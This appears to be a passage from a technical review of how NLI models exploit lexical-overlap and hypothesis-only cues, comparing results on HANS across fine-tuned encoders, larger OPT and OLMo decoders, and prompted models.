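However, a model can shift towards entailment even when overlap falls. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence and corrupted 30% of the content words by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. This left fewer matching words, yet the models shifted towards entailment, with accuracy rising by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and falling by 8 to 29 on contradictions. They suggest that non-entailment is harder to learn from MNLI, so a model that can no longer detect the finer signals relies on whatever overlap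 remains. If they're right, this matters for few-shot fine-tuning, where models are unsure about most pairs.

### Cues in the hypothesis alone

Other shortcuts use only the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses and their labels alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI and 54% of MNLI's matched items correctly, compared with 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common label. Without the premise there is nothing to infer from, so the accuracy above those baselines comes from how people wrote the hypotheses.

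The instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers may explain part of the pattern. They included an example about two dogs running through a field. Its entailed hypothesis replaces "dogs" with "animals", drops the number and adds "outdoors", and all three kinds of change appear across the dataset. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment. The neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a cause. For contradictions, workers tended to use "nobody" and "no", or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is also typical of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

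Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues think that many workers wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Every word in such a hypothesis also appears in the premise, so this habit would explain both the short hypotheses and the success of the lexical overlap heuristic.

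Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The classifier's largest relative gains over always guessing the most common label were on SNLI (69% against 34%) and MNLI (56% against 35%), the only two datasets for which people had written a hypothesis to fit each label. On four of the other eight, it did no better than guessing the most common label. But it reached 87% against 65% on one dataset that a program had made from older annotations, so giveaways can arise even when nobody writes hypotheses to fit the labels.

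Two smaller studies support the idea that annotators' writing habits are a large part of the cause. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) turned questions about films and their answers into inference pairs. The resulting pairs lacked the telltale negations, and hypothesis length had little or no relation to the label. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) found that expert subject matter doesn't prevent the problem. The annotators of a clinical dataset had their own habits, such as repeating the premise with a negation or, for neutral pairs, supplying a likely cause of the patient's condition.

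These cues can raise an in-domain score substantially. Gururangan and colleagues split MNLI's matched test items by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly. ESIM, trained normally on both sentences, scored 86% on the items the classifier got right and 59% on the rest. The second group may be harder for other reasons. ESIM's 59% is also still well above the one-third expected from guessing, so it was not relying on hypothesis cues alone.

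Cues in the hypothesis alone can't separate the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS, since sentences like "The actor paid the judge" appear as hypotheses in both. These cues may still influence a model's answers. HANS hypotheses are short, with no negation and no added purpose or cause, and about half of the SNLI hypotheses with five tokens or fewer are entailments. A model that had learned these cues would tend to predict entailment on HANS for a reason unrelated to overlap, and its score would be similar to that of a model that relied on overlap.

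### What survives when the nouns are gone

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed or shuffled words in the test items and measured how much accuracy was left, to find out whether recent models still benefit from such cues. They tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two sizes of the open model OLMo 3, alongside fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa. They prompted the large models without training them on the task.

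Their main comparison is between MNLI and ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, which left less room for easy cues. To compare systems with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each one kept:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{perturbed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. RoBERTa-base, for example, scored 87.8% on ordinary MNLI items and 72.8% with all nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so $R$ is 39.5 / 54.5, or 72%.

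With nouns removed from the text, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both tasks, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task.

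Removing words also made many models give the same answer to almost every item, which lowers accuracy even when the model still has useful information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they had access to a model's answer scores, by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's $R$ on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

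It also casts doubt on an older result. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MNLI's test items and found that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored 35–36%, about the same as always giving the most common label. It took this as a sign that the models don't exploit hypothesis cues. But a model that gives the same answer whenever the premise is missing would get that score whatever it had learned about hypotheses. With the correction, the six large models for which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report this test kept 17–39% of their above-chance MNLI accuracy when given only the hypothesis.

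### Memorisation as a rival explanation

MNLI has been public for years, so the large models might have recognised its items from their pretraining data, even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this in several ways, including a search of OLMo's published pretraining data for runs of 13 words from each dataset. (They used the data for OLMo 2 because no index for OLMo 3 existed yet.) The search found 21% of MNLI's premises, but more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. Exposure was therefore greater for ANLI, where models kept less of their accuracy. Across 80 comparisons between items with and without a premise in that data, the average difference in accuracy lost was under one point, and the few clear differences went in both directions.

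They also wrote a hypothesis-only classifier and compared the MNLI items it solved with the rest. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the solved items than on the others. When only nouns and verbs were kept, its score fell more on the solved items. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words like "not" and "never", so this reversal is what one would expect if the model had been relying on those words. The commercially hosted models showed no such clear pattern, and GPT-4o's score fell more on the solved items when nouns were removed.

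The best evidence against memorisation comes from 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not under test wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. With nouns removed, the eight models under test kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more of it on the items written to avoid cues. The models can't have memorised these new items, so the pattern can arise without memorisation. The exact figures are less certain, because most items had a single annotator and the hypotheses written to avoid cues were also longer.

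The models scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free items, so they could evidently draw the inference without the usual cues. A high $R$ on MNLI therefore means that a shortcut and a real inference often give the same answer there, not that a model has only shortcuts. The study doesn't separate overlap from the other cues, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that overlap may explain why the hosted models showed no hypothesis-only effect on MNLI itself.

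### Data or architecture

All this suggests that much of the problem comes from the data, but a model's design could also contribute, as it clearly does in Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order.

SPINN, which uses parse trees, seemed to do slightly better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention after the same training. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains some signal against the heuristics and that SPINN's tree structure helped it use that signal. The scores support this only weakly. On the constituent items, SPINN answered entailment for 93% of the hypotheses that follow and 89% of those that don't, a gap of four points where the other two models had none. On the subsequence items, the gap was about two points for all three models, so SPINN's apparent advantage there came from answering entailment less often overall. SPINN was most clearly successful at distinguishing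 "and" from "or". It accepted 89% of clauses joined by "and", which follow, and 80% of clauses joined by "or", which don't.

BERT provides stronger evidence that the problem lies in the training data. It scored 0% on HANS items with subject and object swapped. Yet Goldberg found in 2019 that the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject from other nouns in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is tiny compared with BERT's pretraining text, erased that ability. More probably, BERT could still represent the difference between subject and object, but MNLI did too little to train it to use that difference when judging entailment. BERT's near-perfect HANS score after retraining with similar items also supports this explanation.

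Pretraining probably matters as well as the fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues trained three models with the same basic architecture on MNLI. BERT-base scored 50% on HANS when it started from random weights and 62.5% when it was pretrained, while RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 74%. Because the models shared their fine-tuning data and basic architecture, pretraining is the main candidate for explaining the differences. But the pretrained models still relied on counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. When Tu and colleagues deleted the high-overlap counterexamples, most of the pretrained models fell back to about the level of the randomly initialised one.

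## Does fine-tuning on more examples strengthen the heuristics or weaken them?

Two studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on more examples strengthens the lexical overlap heuristic. One might expect it to, because a random sample of 128 MNLI pairs probably contains no pair that contradicts the heuristic, and a sample of 1,536 should contain only one or a few. In 2021, Utama and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large did worse on HANS as the number of MNLI examples increased. In 2023, Mosbach and colleagues found in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that large OPT models did better on HANS with more examples. The studies disagree less than they seem to, because their models differed greatly in size and probably also in how well they did before fine-tuning.

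### RoBERTa-large loses accuracy on HANS

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with a pattern and the label words Yes, Maybe and No. They used between 16 and 512 examples per label, drew five random samples at each size and reported the median. They also tested the model zero-shot, with the pattern but before any fine-tuning. The next table compares zero-shot scores with scores after training on 512 examples per label, for RoBERTa-large and three other models.

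| Model | MNLI, zero-shot | MNLI, fine-tuned | HANS, zero-shot | HANS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1% | 84.3% | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 74.4% | 58.1% | 49.9% |
| BERT-large | 45.3% | 70.9% | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-base | 43.5% | 63.2% | 55.9% | 50.1% |

All four models improved a good deal on MNLI and got worse on HANS. RoBERTa-large changed most on the lexical overlap items. Its accuracy rose to 100% on those where the premise entails the hypothesis and fell below 10% on those where it doesn't.

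An overall HANS score of 62.6% means the model answered "entailment" about 25 percentage points more often when that was right than when it was wrong. At 54.8%, the gap is under 10 points. The model may still have been able to tell entailment from non-entailment, since a strong bias towards one answer can hide that ability.

The scoring method may also exaggerate the fall on the non-entailment half. Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of Maybe and No, which favours non-entailment when a model is unsure. RoBERTa-large was probably unsure about many items before fine-tuning. However, this bias can't explain the overall score of 62.6%.

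Scores also fell with other patterns and datasets. With three other patterns, RoBERTa-large scored 61–62% on HANS before fine-tuning and 53–56% after it. Training on SNLI lowered models' scores from 64.7% to 50.1% on the Scramble Test, which contains pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". Models trained to recognise duplicate questions also got worse on PAWS, where the two questions share nearly all their words but may mean different things.

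A classifier head did slightly worse than the pattern, scoring 81.4% on MNLI and 52.6% on HANS after fine-tuning on 512 examples per label. With few training examples, its HANS answers were close to random. Once it had enough data to learn the task, it labelled almost every HANS item as entailment.

### The forgetting hypothesis

Utama and colleagues think that fine-tuning damages something useful that the model learned in pretraining. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting: a network trained on new data gets worse at what it could do before. If that is the cause, keeping the weights close to their pretrained values should help. Utama and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the loss:

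$$L = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\theta_i$ is the current value of a weight and $\theta_i^*$ is its value before fine-tuning. The constant $\lambda$, set to 5,000, controls how strongly moving the weights is penalised. The number $\alpha$ rises from near 0 to near 1 during training and passes one half when 60% of the updates are done, so the penalty dominates early on and the ordinary loss dominates towards the end.

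A penalty of this size strongly restricts how far the weights can move at first. If each of RoBERTa-large's 350 million weights moved by 0.00001, the penalty would be about 88 before weighting by $1 - \alpha$. By comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to three labels has an ordinary loss of 1.1.

They also tried the cruder method of freezing the lowest 6, 12 or 18 of the model's 24 layers and training only the rest.

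| Training on 512 examples per label | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no penalty | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| All weights, with the penalty | 82.7% | 60.2% |
| Lowest 6 layers frozen | 84.2% | 52.9% |
| Lowest 12 layers frozen | 83.5% | 54.3% |
| Lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5% | 61.6% |

The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. It also raised scores on the Scramble Test by 5.3 points and on PAWS by 7.5. On HANS, it helped most with the lexical overlap items, and at around 32 examples per label. Freezing 18 layers recovered more of the HANS score than the penalty did, but it lowered MNLI accuracy by 7.8 points and the Scramble score to 45.3%, below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing fewer layers didn't help on HANS.

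These results fit the forgetting hypothesis, though the penalty could also work by making the model learn less of everything, including the heuristic. The small loss on MNLI makes that explanation less likely.

In another partial test, Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with adapters, which are small layers added to a network whose pretrained weights stay fixed. With 1,024 randomly chosen MNLI pairs, the model scored 80.7% on MNLI and 67.8% on HANS, well above the 54.8% on HANS that Utama and colleagues got by training all the weights on 1,536 pairs. But when Bhargava and colleagues chose the 1,024 pairs to be as varied as possible, MNLI accuracy rose to 85% and HANS accuracy fell to 57.5%. So keeping the pretrained weights fixed doesn't by itself prevent a low HANS score, and the choice of examples can matter as much as the training method.

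"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word, because a fine-tuned model may still represent who did what to whom but not use that information when choosing a label, as McCoy and colleagues argued about BERT. The penalty would help whether the model has lost the information or just doesn't use it.

### More examples or more updates

A larger sample also means more weight updates if the number of epochs (passes through the data) stays the same. Utama and colleagues separated the effects of sample size and number of updates by training on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 epochs, and on 512 per label for up to about ten. With batches of eight, one epoch on the larger sample takes 192 updates, as many as 16 epochs on the smaller one.

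In both settings, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items dropped in the early epochs and then changed little. After the same number of updates, the model trained on the smaller sample did better on HANS overall. The number of examples therefore seems to matter more than the number of updates.

Utama and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger sample contains more pairs that fit the heuristic. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, a random sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs almost certainly contains some that directly support the lexical overlap heuristic, while a sample of 96 often contains none.

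The HANS score also dropped at 32 examples per label, so that can't be the whole explanation. The link between partial overlap and entailment is looser but present in many more pairs, and it probably contributes.

### Larger OPT models gain accuracy

To compare fine-tuning with prompting fairly, Mosbach and colleagues used the same number of examples and the same seven OPT models for both, all pretrained on the same text. For fine-tuning, they sampled up to 128 examples from RTE, or from MNLI without its neutral pairs, with ten data seeds for each sample size. They used a minimal pattern, with a question mark after the two sentences and Yes or No as the answer. They tested only on the lexical overlap items of HANS, because early experiments had shown similar trends on the other two groups.

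The next table gives average results with 16 training examples. (The averages come from combining the published scores of prompted OPT-30B with the published differences between prompting and fine-tuning, so they may be off by a point. They use the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy in each run.)

| OPT model | MNLI | HANS after MNLI | RTE | HANS after RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 60% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
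| 350M | 62% | 50% | 58% | 51% |
| 1.3B | 66% | 52% | 61% | 52% |
| 2.7B | 67% | 51% | 64% | 53% |
| 6.7B | 65% | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| 13B | 70% | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| 30B | 65% | 57% | 63% | 59% |

Models with up to 2.7 billion parameters stay close to chance on HANS, and accuracy rises by about nine points between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. But the 6.7-billion model's in-domain accuracy is slightly lower than the 2.7-billion model's on both MNLI and RTE. Larger models don't always do better on HANS, since the 30-billion model scores lower than the next two smaller models.

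More training data widened the difference between small and large models. As the sample grew from 16 to 128 examples, the smallest models improved in-domain while their HANS scores stayed low, much as Utama and colleagues had found. The larger models improved on both. The paper's main plots use the checkpoint with the best HANS score in each run, which inflates the results, but the same trend appears when checkpoints are selected by in-domain accuracy instead.

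Two further experiments suggest that the effect of size extends beyond OPT and beyond one training method. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another openly available family of models, all trained on the same text in the same order. With 16 examples, the 12-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher on HANS, on average, than the 410-million-parameter one. With 128 examples, Pythia models improved greatly in-domain and on HANS, and the effect of size was clearer.

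Larger OPT models fine-tuned on 16 RTE pairs did better on both RTE and HANS, whether they used a classifier head, a pattern, or a pattern with LoRA. The pattern therefore isn't what makes larger models generalise better.

The paper doesn't split its HANS scores into halves, so they don't show how strongly the larger models still lean towards entailment.

### Results with 32, 64 and 128 examples

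Boglioni and colleagues give exact HANS scores for three sample sizes. They fine-tuned four OPT models and three sizes of OLMo2, a newer open family. Each score is the average of three runs, followed by the spread between them, and comes from the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy. The scores after training on MNLI were:

| Model | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
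| OPT-2.7B | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 51.7 ± 1.5 | 51.7 ± 2.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 52.1 ± 1.2 | 54.5 ± 3.5 | 55.5 ± 7.8 |
| OPT-13B | 53.4 ± 0.9 | 55.0 ± 2.5 | 57.0 ± 7.3 |
| OPT-30B | 52.3 ± 3.8 | 57.5 ± 1.7 | 59.3 ± 6.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 51.2 ± 0.6 | 51.0 ± 1.7 | 52.7 ± 2.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 52.2 ± 0.5 | 51.6 ± 1.3 | 51.3 ± 2.5 |
| OLMo2-32B | 55.0 ± 3.1 | 60.4 ± 5.8 | 61.5 ± 7.4 |

After training on SNLI they were:

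| Model | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 52.0 ± 1.6 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 51.4 ± 1.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 53.3 ± 1.4 | 54.3 ± 2.8 | 54.9 ± 2.4 |
| OPT-13B | 57.1 ± 4.0 | 54.4 ± 3.9 | 53.4 ± 3.0 |
| OPT-30B | 53.4 ± 5.5 | 64.7 ± 4.0 | 58.8 ± 5.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 49.9 ± 0.6 | 52.4 ± 2.1 | 61.8 ± 3.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 52.5 ± 1.2 | 53.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.2 |
| OLMo2-32B | 52.6 ± 2.7 | 60.7 ± 1.7 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |

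The score is higher with 128 examples than with 32 in 11 of the 14 rows. On MNLI, it rises steadily for the three largest OPT models and for OLMo2-32B. On SNLI, OPT-30B peaks at 64 examples and OPT-13B declines throughout.

With three runs per score, many of these changes could be due to chance. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the drop in OPT-30B's HANS score from 64.7 to 58.8 when fine-tuned on SNLI is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and the rise from 52.3 to 59.3 when fine-tuned on MNLI is about 1.7 times. OLMo2-32B's rise from 52.6 to 66.7 when fine-tuned on SNLI is more than six times its standard error and is the clearest case of a model improving on HANS with more examples.

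As the sample grew from 32 to 128 examples, OPT-2.7B's accuracy on MNLI rose from 58.8% to 81.6%, but its HANS score changed by only 0.3 points. OLMo2-13B's HANS scores also stayed flat after MNLI training, but they are weaker evidence about heuristics because the model had barely learned the task, reaching only 61.2% on MNLI even with 128 examples.

Even the models that improved gained much more in-domain than on HANS. Over the same range, OPT-30B gained 21 points on MNLI and seven on HANS.

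### Different starting points

The final scores in the two studies differ little, though both studies describe their results in terms of change. RoBERTa-large scored 54.8% on HANS after training on 1,536 MNLI pairs. OPT-30B scored 59.3% after 128 examples in Boglioni and colleagues' experiments and about 57% after 16 in Mosbach and colleagues', on the lexical overlap items alone. All of these scores are a little above chance.

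The models' starting points differ more. RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% before it saw any labelled examples, which is higher than OPT-30B's score after 128, so it could lose several points. The OPT papers don't give zero-shot scores for HANS, but OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters scored only about 50% when prompted with 16 solved examples. A model that starts near 50% can hardly score lower, so any noticeable change will be a gain.

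The two studies don't conflict at similar model sizes. OPT-350M has about as many parameters as RoBERTa-large and stayed at about 50% on HANS. After fine-tuning, BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base scored within 0.1 points of 50%. The remaining question is why OPT models with several billion parameters improve when smaller models of either kind don't.

### HANS subset, labels, counting and training length

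Several differences in method between the two studies could have affected the results, but none explains the conflict well.

Mosbach and colleagues tested only on the lexical overlap items. That makes the conflict sharper, because RoBERTa-large lost the most accuracy on those items. It scored 100% on the entailed ones and under 10% on the others, so its overall accuracy on this group was below about 55%. But the choice of items may help explain why OPT-6.7B scored about 60% in their study and only 52.1% in that of Boglioni and colleagues, who don't mention leaving any HANS items out. Models that are starting to use word order can do much better on the lexical overlap items than on the rest, as RoBERTa-base did in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments.

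Another difference between the studies is that Utama and colleagues kept MNLI's neutral pairs as a third label, while Mosbach and colleagues dropped them. But merging the neutral pairs with contradiction instead gave an even better relationship between in-domain and HANS accuracy, so dropping them did not produce the OPT result.

Dropping the neutral pairs also barely changes the share of counterexamples in MNLI's training data. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) counted the counterexamples by label in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* They make up 0.062% of the data with the neutral pairs and 0.066% without them.

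How examples are counted matters for reading the papers but does little to resolve their conflict. The two ranges of sample sizes overlap at 48 and 96 pairs (16 and 32 per label), and RoBERTa-large's accuracy on non-entailed items was already falling at 96. The samples of several hundred pairs, which only Utama and colleagues used, therefore don't fully explain the conflict.

Training length was roughly comparable too. Mosbach and colleagues made 160 updates on their largest samples. Utama and colleagues made 120 in their shortest run on 96 pairs, which took ten epochs in batches of eight. Their longer runs on the same pairs gave similar HANS results.

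### Training on all of MNLI

Training length and model size matter a great deal when the model learns from the whole of MNLI. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models with a classifier head and tested them on the lexical overlap items after one epoch and after six. They trained each model six times and reported medians. In the table, the overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves.

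| Model | Entailed, 1 epoch | Non-entailed, 1 epoch | Overall | Entailed, 6 epochs | Non-entailed, 6 epochs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 99.9% | 0.2% | 50% | 97.6% | 2.7% | 50% |
| BERT-medium | 84.6% | 13.4% | 49% | 70.8% | 33.7% | 52% |
| BERT-base | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
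| RoBERTa-large | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by subtracting the non-entailed score from the entailed one. With longer training, this difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 for BERT-base. But most of the model's gain on non-entailed items was offset by losses on entailed ones, so its overall accuracy rose by only about two points. It had mostly stopped favouring entailment without learning to tell the two kinds of item apart. BERT-large and both RoBERTa models did learn to distinguish them. RoBERTa-base's overall accuracy rose by about 33 points between the first epoch and the sixth, while its accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs rose by 1.2.

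Bhargava and colleagues found a similar effect of size across all of HANS. Four small versions of BERT, with 4 to 42 million parameters, scored 50–51%, so added size made little difference in that range. BERT-base scored 54%, BERT-large 72%, RoBERTa-base 73% and RoBERTa-large 80%.

Parameter count isn't the only thing that matters, though. ALBERT-base, which uses the same weights in every layer, has only 11 million parameters and scored 67%. The training code also made a difference. With Bhargava and colleagues' own implementation, BERT-base averaged 69% after four epochs, 15 points more than with a standard one, while its accuracy on MNLI was practically the same.

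Tu and colleagues also report that better HANS scores required longer training, and Min and colleagues note that training BERT-base for more than ten epochs improved its HANS results significantly. Tu and colleagues' explanation, that the few counterexamples in MNLI take a long time to learn, fits both findings. It also suggests why extra epochs did so little for Utama and colleagues. If a sample contains no counterexamples, the model can't learn from them no matter how many epochs it trains for.

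For RoBERTa-large, more data seems to make the heuristics stronger at first and then weaker. The model scored 62.6% on HANS with no examples. With a classifier head, it scored 52.6% after fine-tuning on 1,536 pairs and about 80% after all 392,702. These figures come from different studies with different training settings, but the differences between them are large. The 80% score also shows that a model with 350 million parameters is large enough to do well on HANS, though it needs far more examples than the few-shot studies used.

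No single study follows one model across the whole range of training set sizes, and reliance on the heuristics may not change steadily as examples are added. Bhargava and colleagues sorted MNLI pairs by how confidently a model predicted the correct label during training. They then trained RoBERTa-large on easy pairs followed by increasing numbers of hard ones. At about 25% of the data, the model did well on both MNLI and HANS, but when they added another 13%, its HANS score fell again. BERT-base never did well on both, whether it was trained this way or on growing random samples, and it continued to answer entailment for most HANS items.

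Zhang and Pavlick saw similar irregularities in a larger model. They trained Llama-2-7B with a classifier head on between 5,000 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, then trained it further on either more MNLI pairs or pairs generated by another copy of the model. HANS accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. When the initial training used 20,000 pairs, HANS accuracy fell during further training while MNLI accuracy rose. When it used the full dataset, HANS accuracy fell considerably, but not steadily.

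### Model size and model type

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Utama and colleagues to model size. The evidence mostly supports this explanation. Within the OPT and Pythia families, the models share the same pretraining data and differ only in size, and the larger ones score higher on HANS. Results from fine-tuning a different type of model on all of MNLI also support the explanation.

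But the two few-shot studies also differ in the type of model, so the published results can't fully separate the effect of type from that of size. RoBERTa and BERT are encoders, which can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it in. OPT, Pythia and OLMo2 are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. All the larger models in the few-shot experiments are decoders, and Utama and colleagues tested only encoders. An encoder with several billion parameters might also improve with a few dozen examples, or it might lose accuracy as RoBERTa-large did.

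Size could matter because larger models make better use of rare examples. Bandel and colleagues looked for signs of this in models that had not yet been fine-tuned. They took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles, used three GPT-2 models to pick out the most and least probable fifths, and measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words. BERT-large's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4% lower than BERT-base's on the probable sentences and 15% lower on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%. So larger models are better mainly at unusual text, and they may also learn more from the unusual pairs in MNLI. This evidence is indirect, since predicting a rare sentence and learning from a rare label are different tasks.

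This explanation works better for full-data training than for training on 16 pairs, because a sample that small usually contains no counterexample to learn from. Without one, different rules fit the sample equally well, and the model's existing tendencies must determine which it learns.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this with an artificial task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples, each with two input numbers and one answer. The answer was always two more than the first number and two less than the second, so the data fit both rules equally well. They then tested the model on inputs where the rules disagree. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model applied the first rule in 65.3% of the tests and the second in 34.7%. The examples had taught it the arithmetic,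 but its preference for one number must have come from another source, such as its pretraining or the order of the inputs.

A few NLI examples may work in the same way, teaching the model what Yes and No mean in this task while its earlier training influences whether it uses word order or word overlap to choose between them. If larger pretrained models are more likely to use word order, their HANS scores can rise even though the fine-tuning examples contain no evidence against the heuristics. This would fit the jump between OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B at 16 examples, though nobody has tested it directly on those models.

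Zhang and Pavlick also trained Llama-2-7B on a deliberately biased set in which every entailment had full lexical overlap and no other pair did. As training continued, its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items of HANS dropped towards zero. So a model larger than OPT-6.7B can still adopt the heuristic when it gives the right label for every training example.

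## Do models that are only prompted rely on the heuristics less?

In-context learning, in which a model only reads a few examples in its prompt, leaves the model's weights unchanged, which suggests that it should generalise better than fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues argued in 2022 that a large model can pick up almost any accidental regularity in a training set, and that the training sets for single tasks are narrow, so fine-tuning tends to teach those regularities along with the task.

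### GPT-3 against BERT and RoBERTa

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) provided evidence for this view in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*. They put 16 random MNLI examples into the prompt of GPT-3 (a later version, also known as GPT-3.5) and compared the model with BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which they had trained on MNLI in the ordinary way.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 14.8 |
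| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 12.0 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 77.6% | 75.3% | 2.3 |

RoBERTa-large has a higher HANS score than prompted GPT-3. GPT-3's score drops less from MNLI to HANS only because its MNLI score is much lower, though Si and colleagues conclude from the small drop that prompting GPT-3 is more robust.

Subtracting one score from the other is also misleading because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two. A model that guessed on both would go from 33% to 50% and seem to improve by 17 points. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, GPT-3 falls from 66 on MNLI to 51 on HANS, and RoBERTa-large falls from 84 to 54. GPT-3 still loses less than RoBERTa-large, but its loss is no longer negligible.

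Some of RoBERTa's lead on MNLI may also come from learning how MNLI's annotators label ambiguous pairs, which wouldn't help on HANS. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong when prompted, and found that every label was open to some interpretation. A prompted model has little chance to learn the annotators' conventions from 16 examples.

GPT-3's advantage was much clearer on PAWS, the test of near-identical questions, where it scored 73.7% and the two fine-tuned models scored about 40%. But GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, used 16 examples rather than a full training set, and learned from a prompt rather than through fine-tuning. Any of these differences could explain the result.

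Awadalla and colleagues also found in 2022 that prompting was more robust, but they studied question answering. According to *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, they only used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters when they studied how model size affects fine-tuning.

### The same OPT models, fine-tuned and prompted

Mosbach and colleagues' OPT experiments compare prompting and fine-tuning with the same model sizes and data. The next table shows the models' average HANS scores when prompted with 16 examples, and how many points higher or lower the same models scored after fine-tuning on 16. The differences are as published, but the prompted scores are calculated by combining published figures and may be off by a point. The fine-tuned scores use the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy, and all the HANS items are from the lexical overlap group.

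| OPT model | Prompted, RTE examples | Fine-tuning minus prompting | Prompted, MNLI examples | Fine-tuning minus prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 350M | 50% | +1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.3B | 50% | +2 | 51% | +1 |
| 2.7B | 50% | +3 | 50% | +1 |
| 6.7B | 50% | +12 | 51% | +9 |
| 13B | 53% | +11 | 53% | +8 |
| 30B | 61% | −2 | 57% | 0 |

Fine-tuning clearly beats prompting only for the models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which score 8 to 12 points higher when fine-tuned. Smaller models score close to chance with either method. At 30 billion parameters the advantage disappears, partly because prompting works better than it does at 13 billion and partly because fine-tuning works worse.

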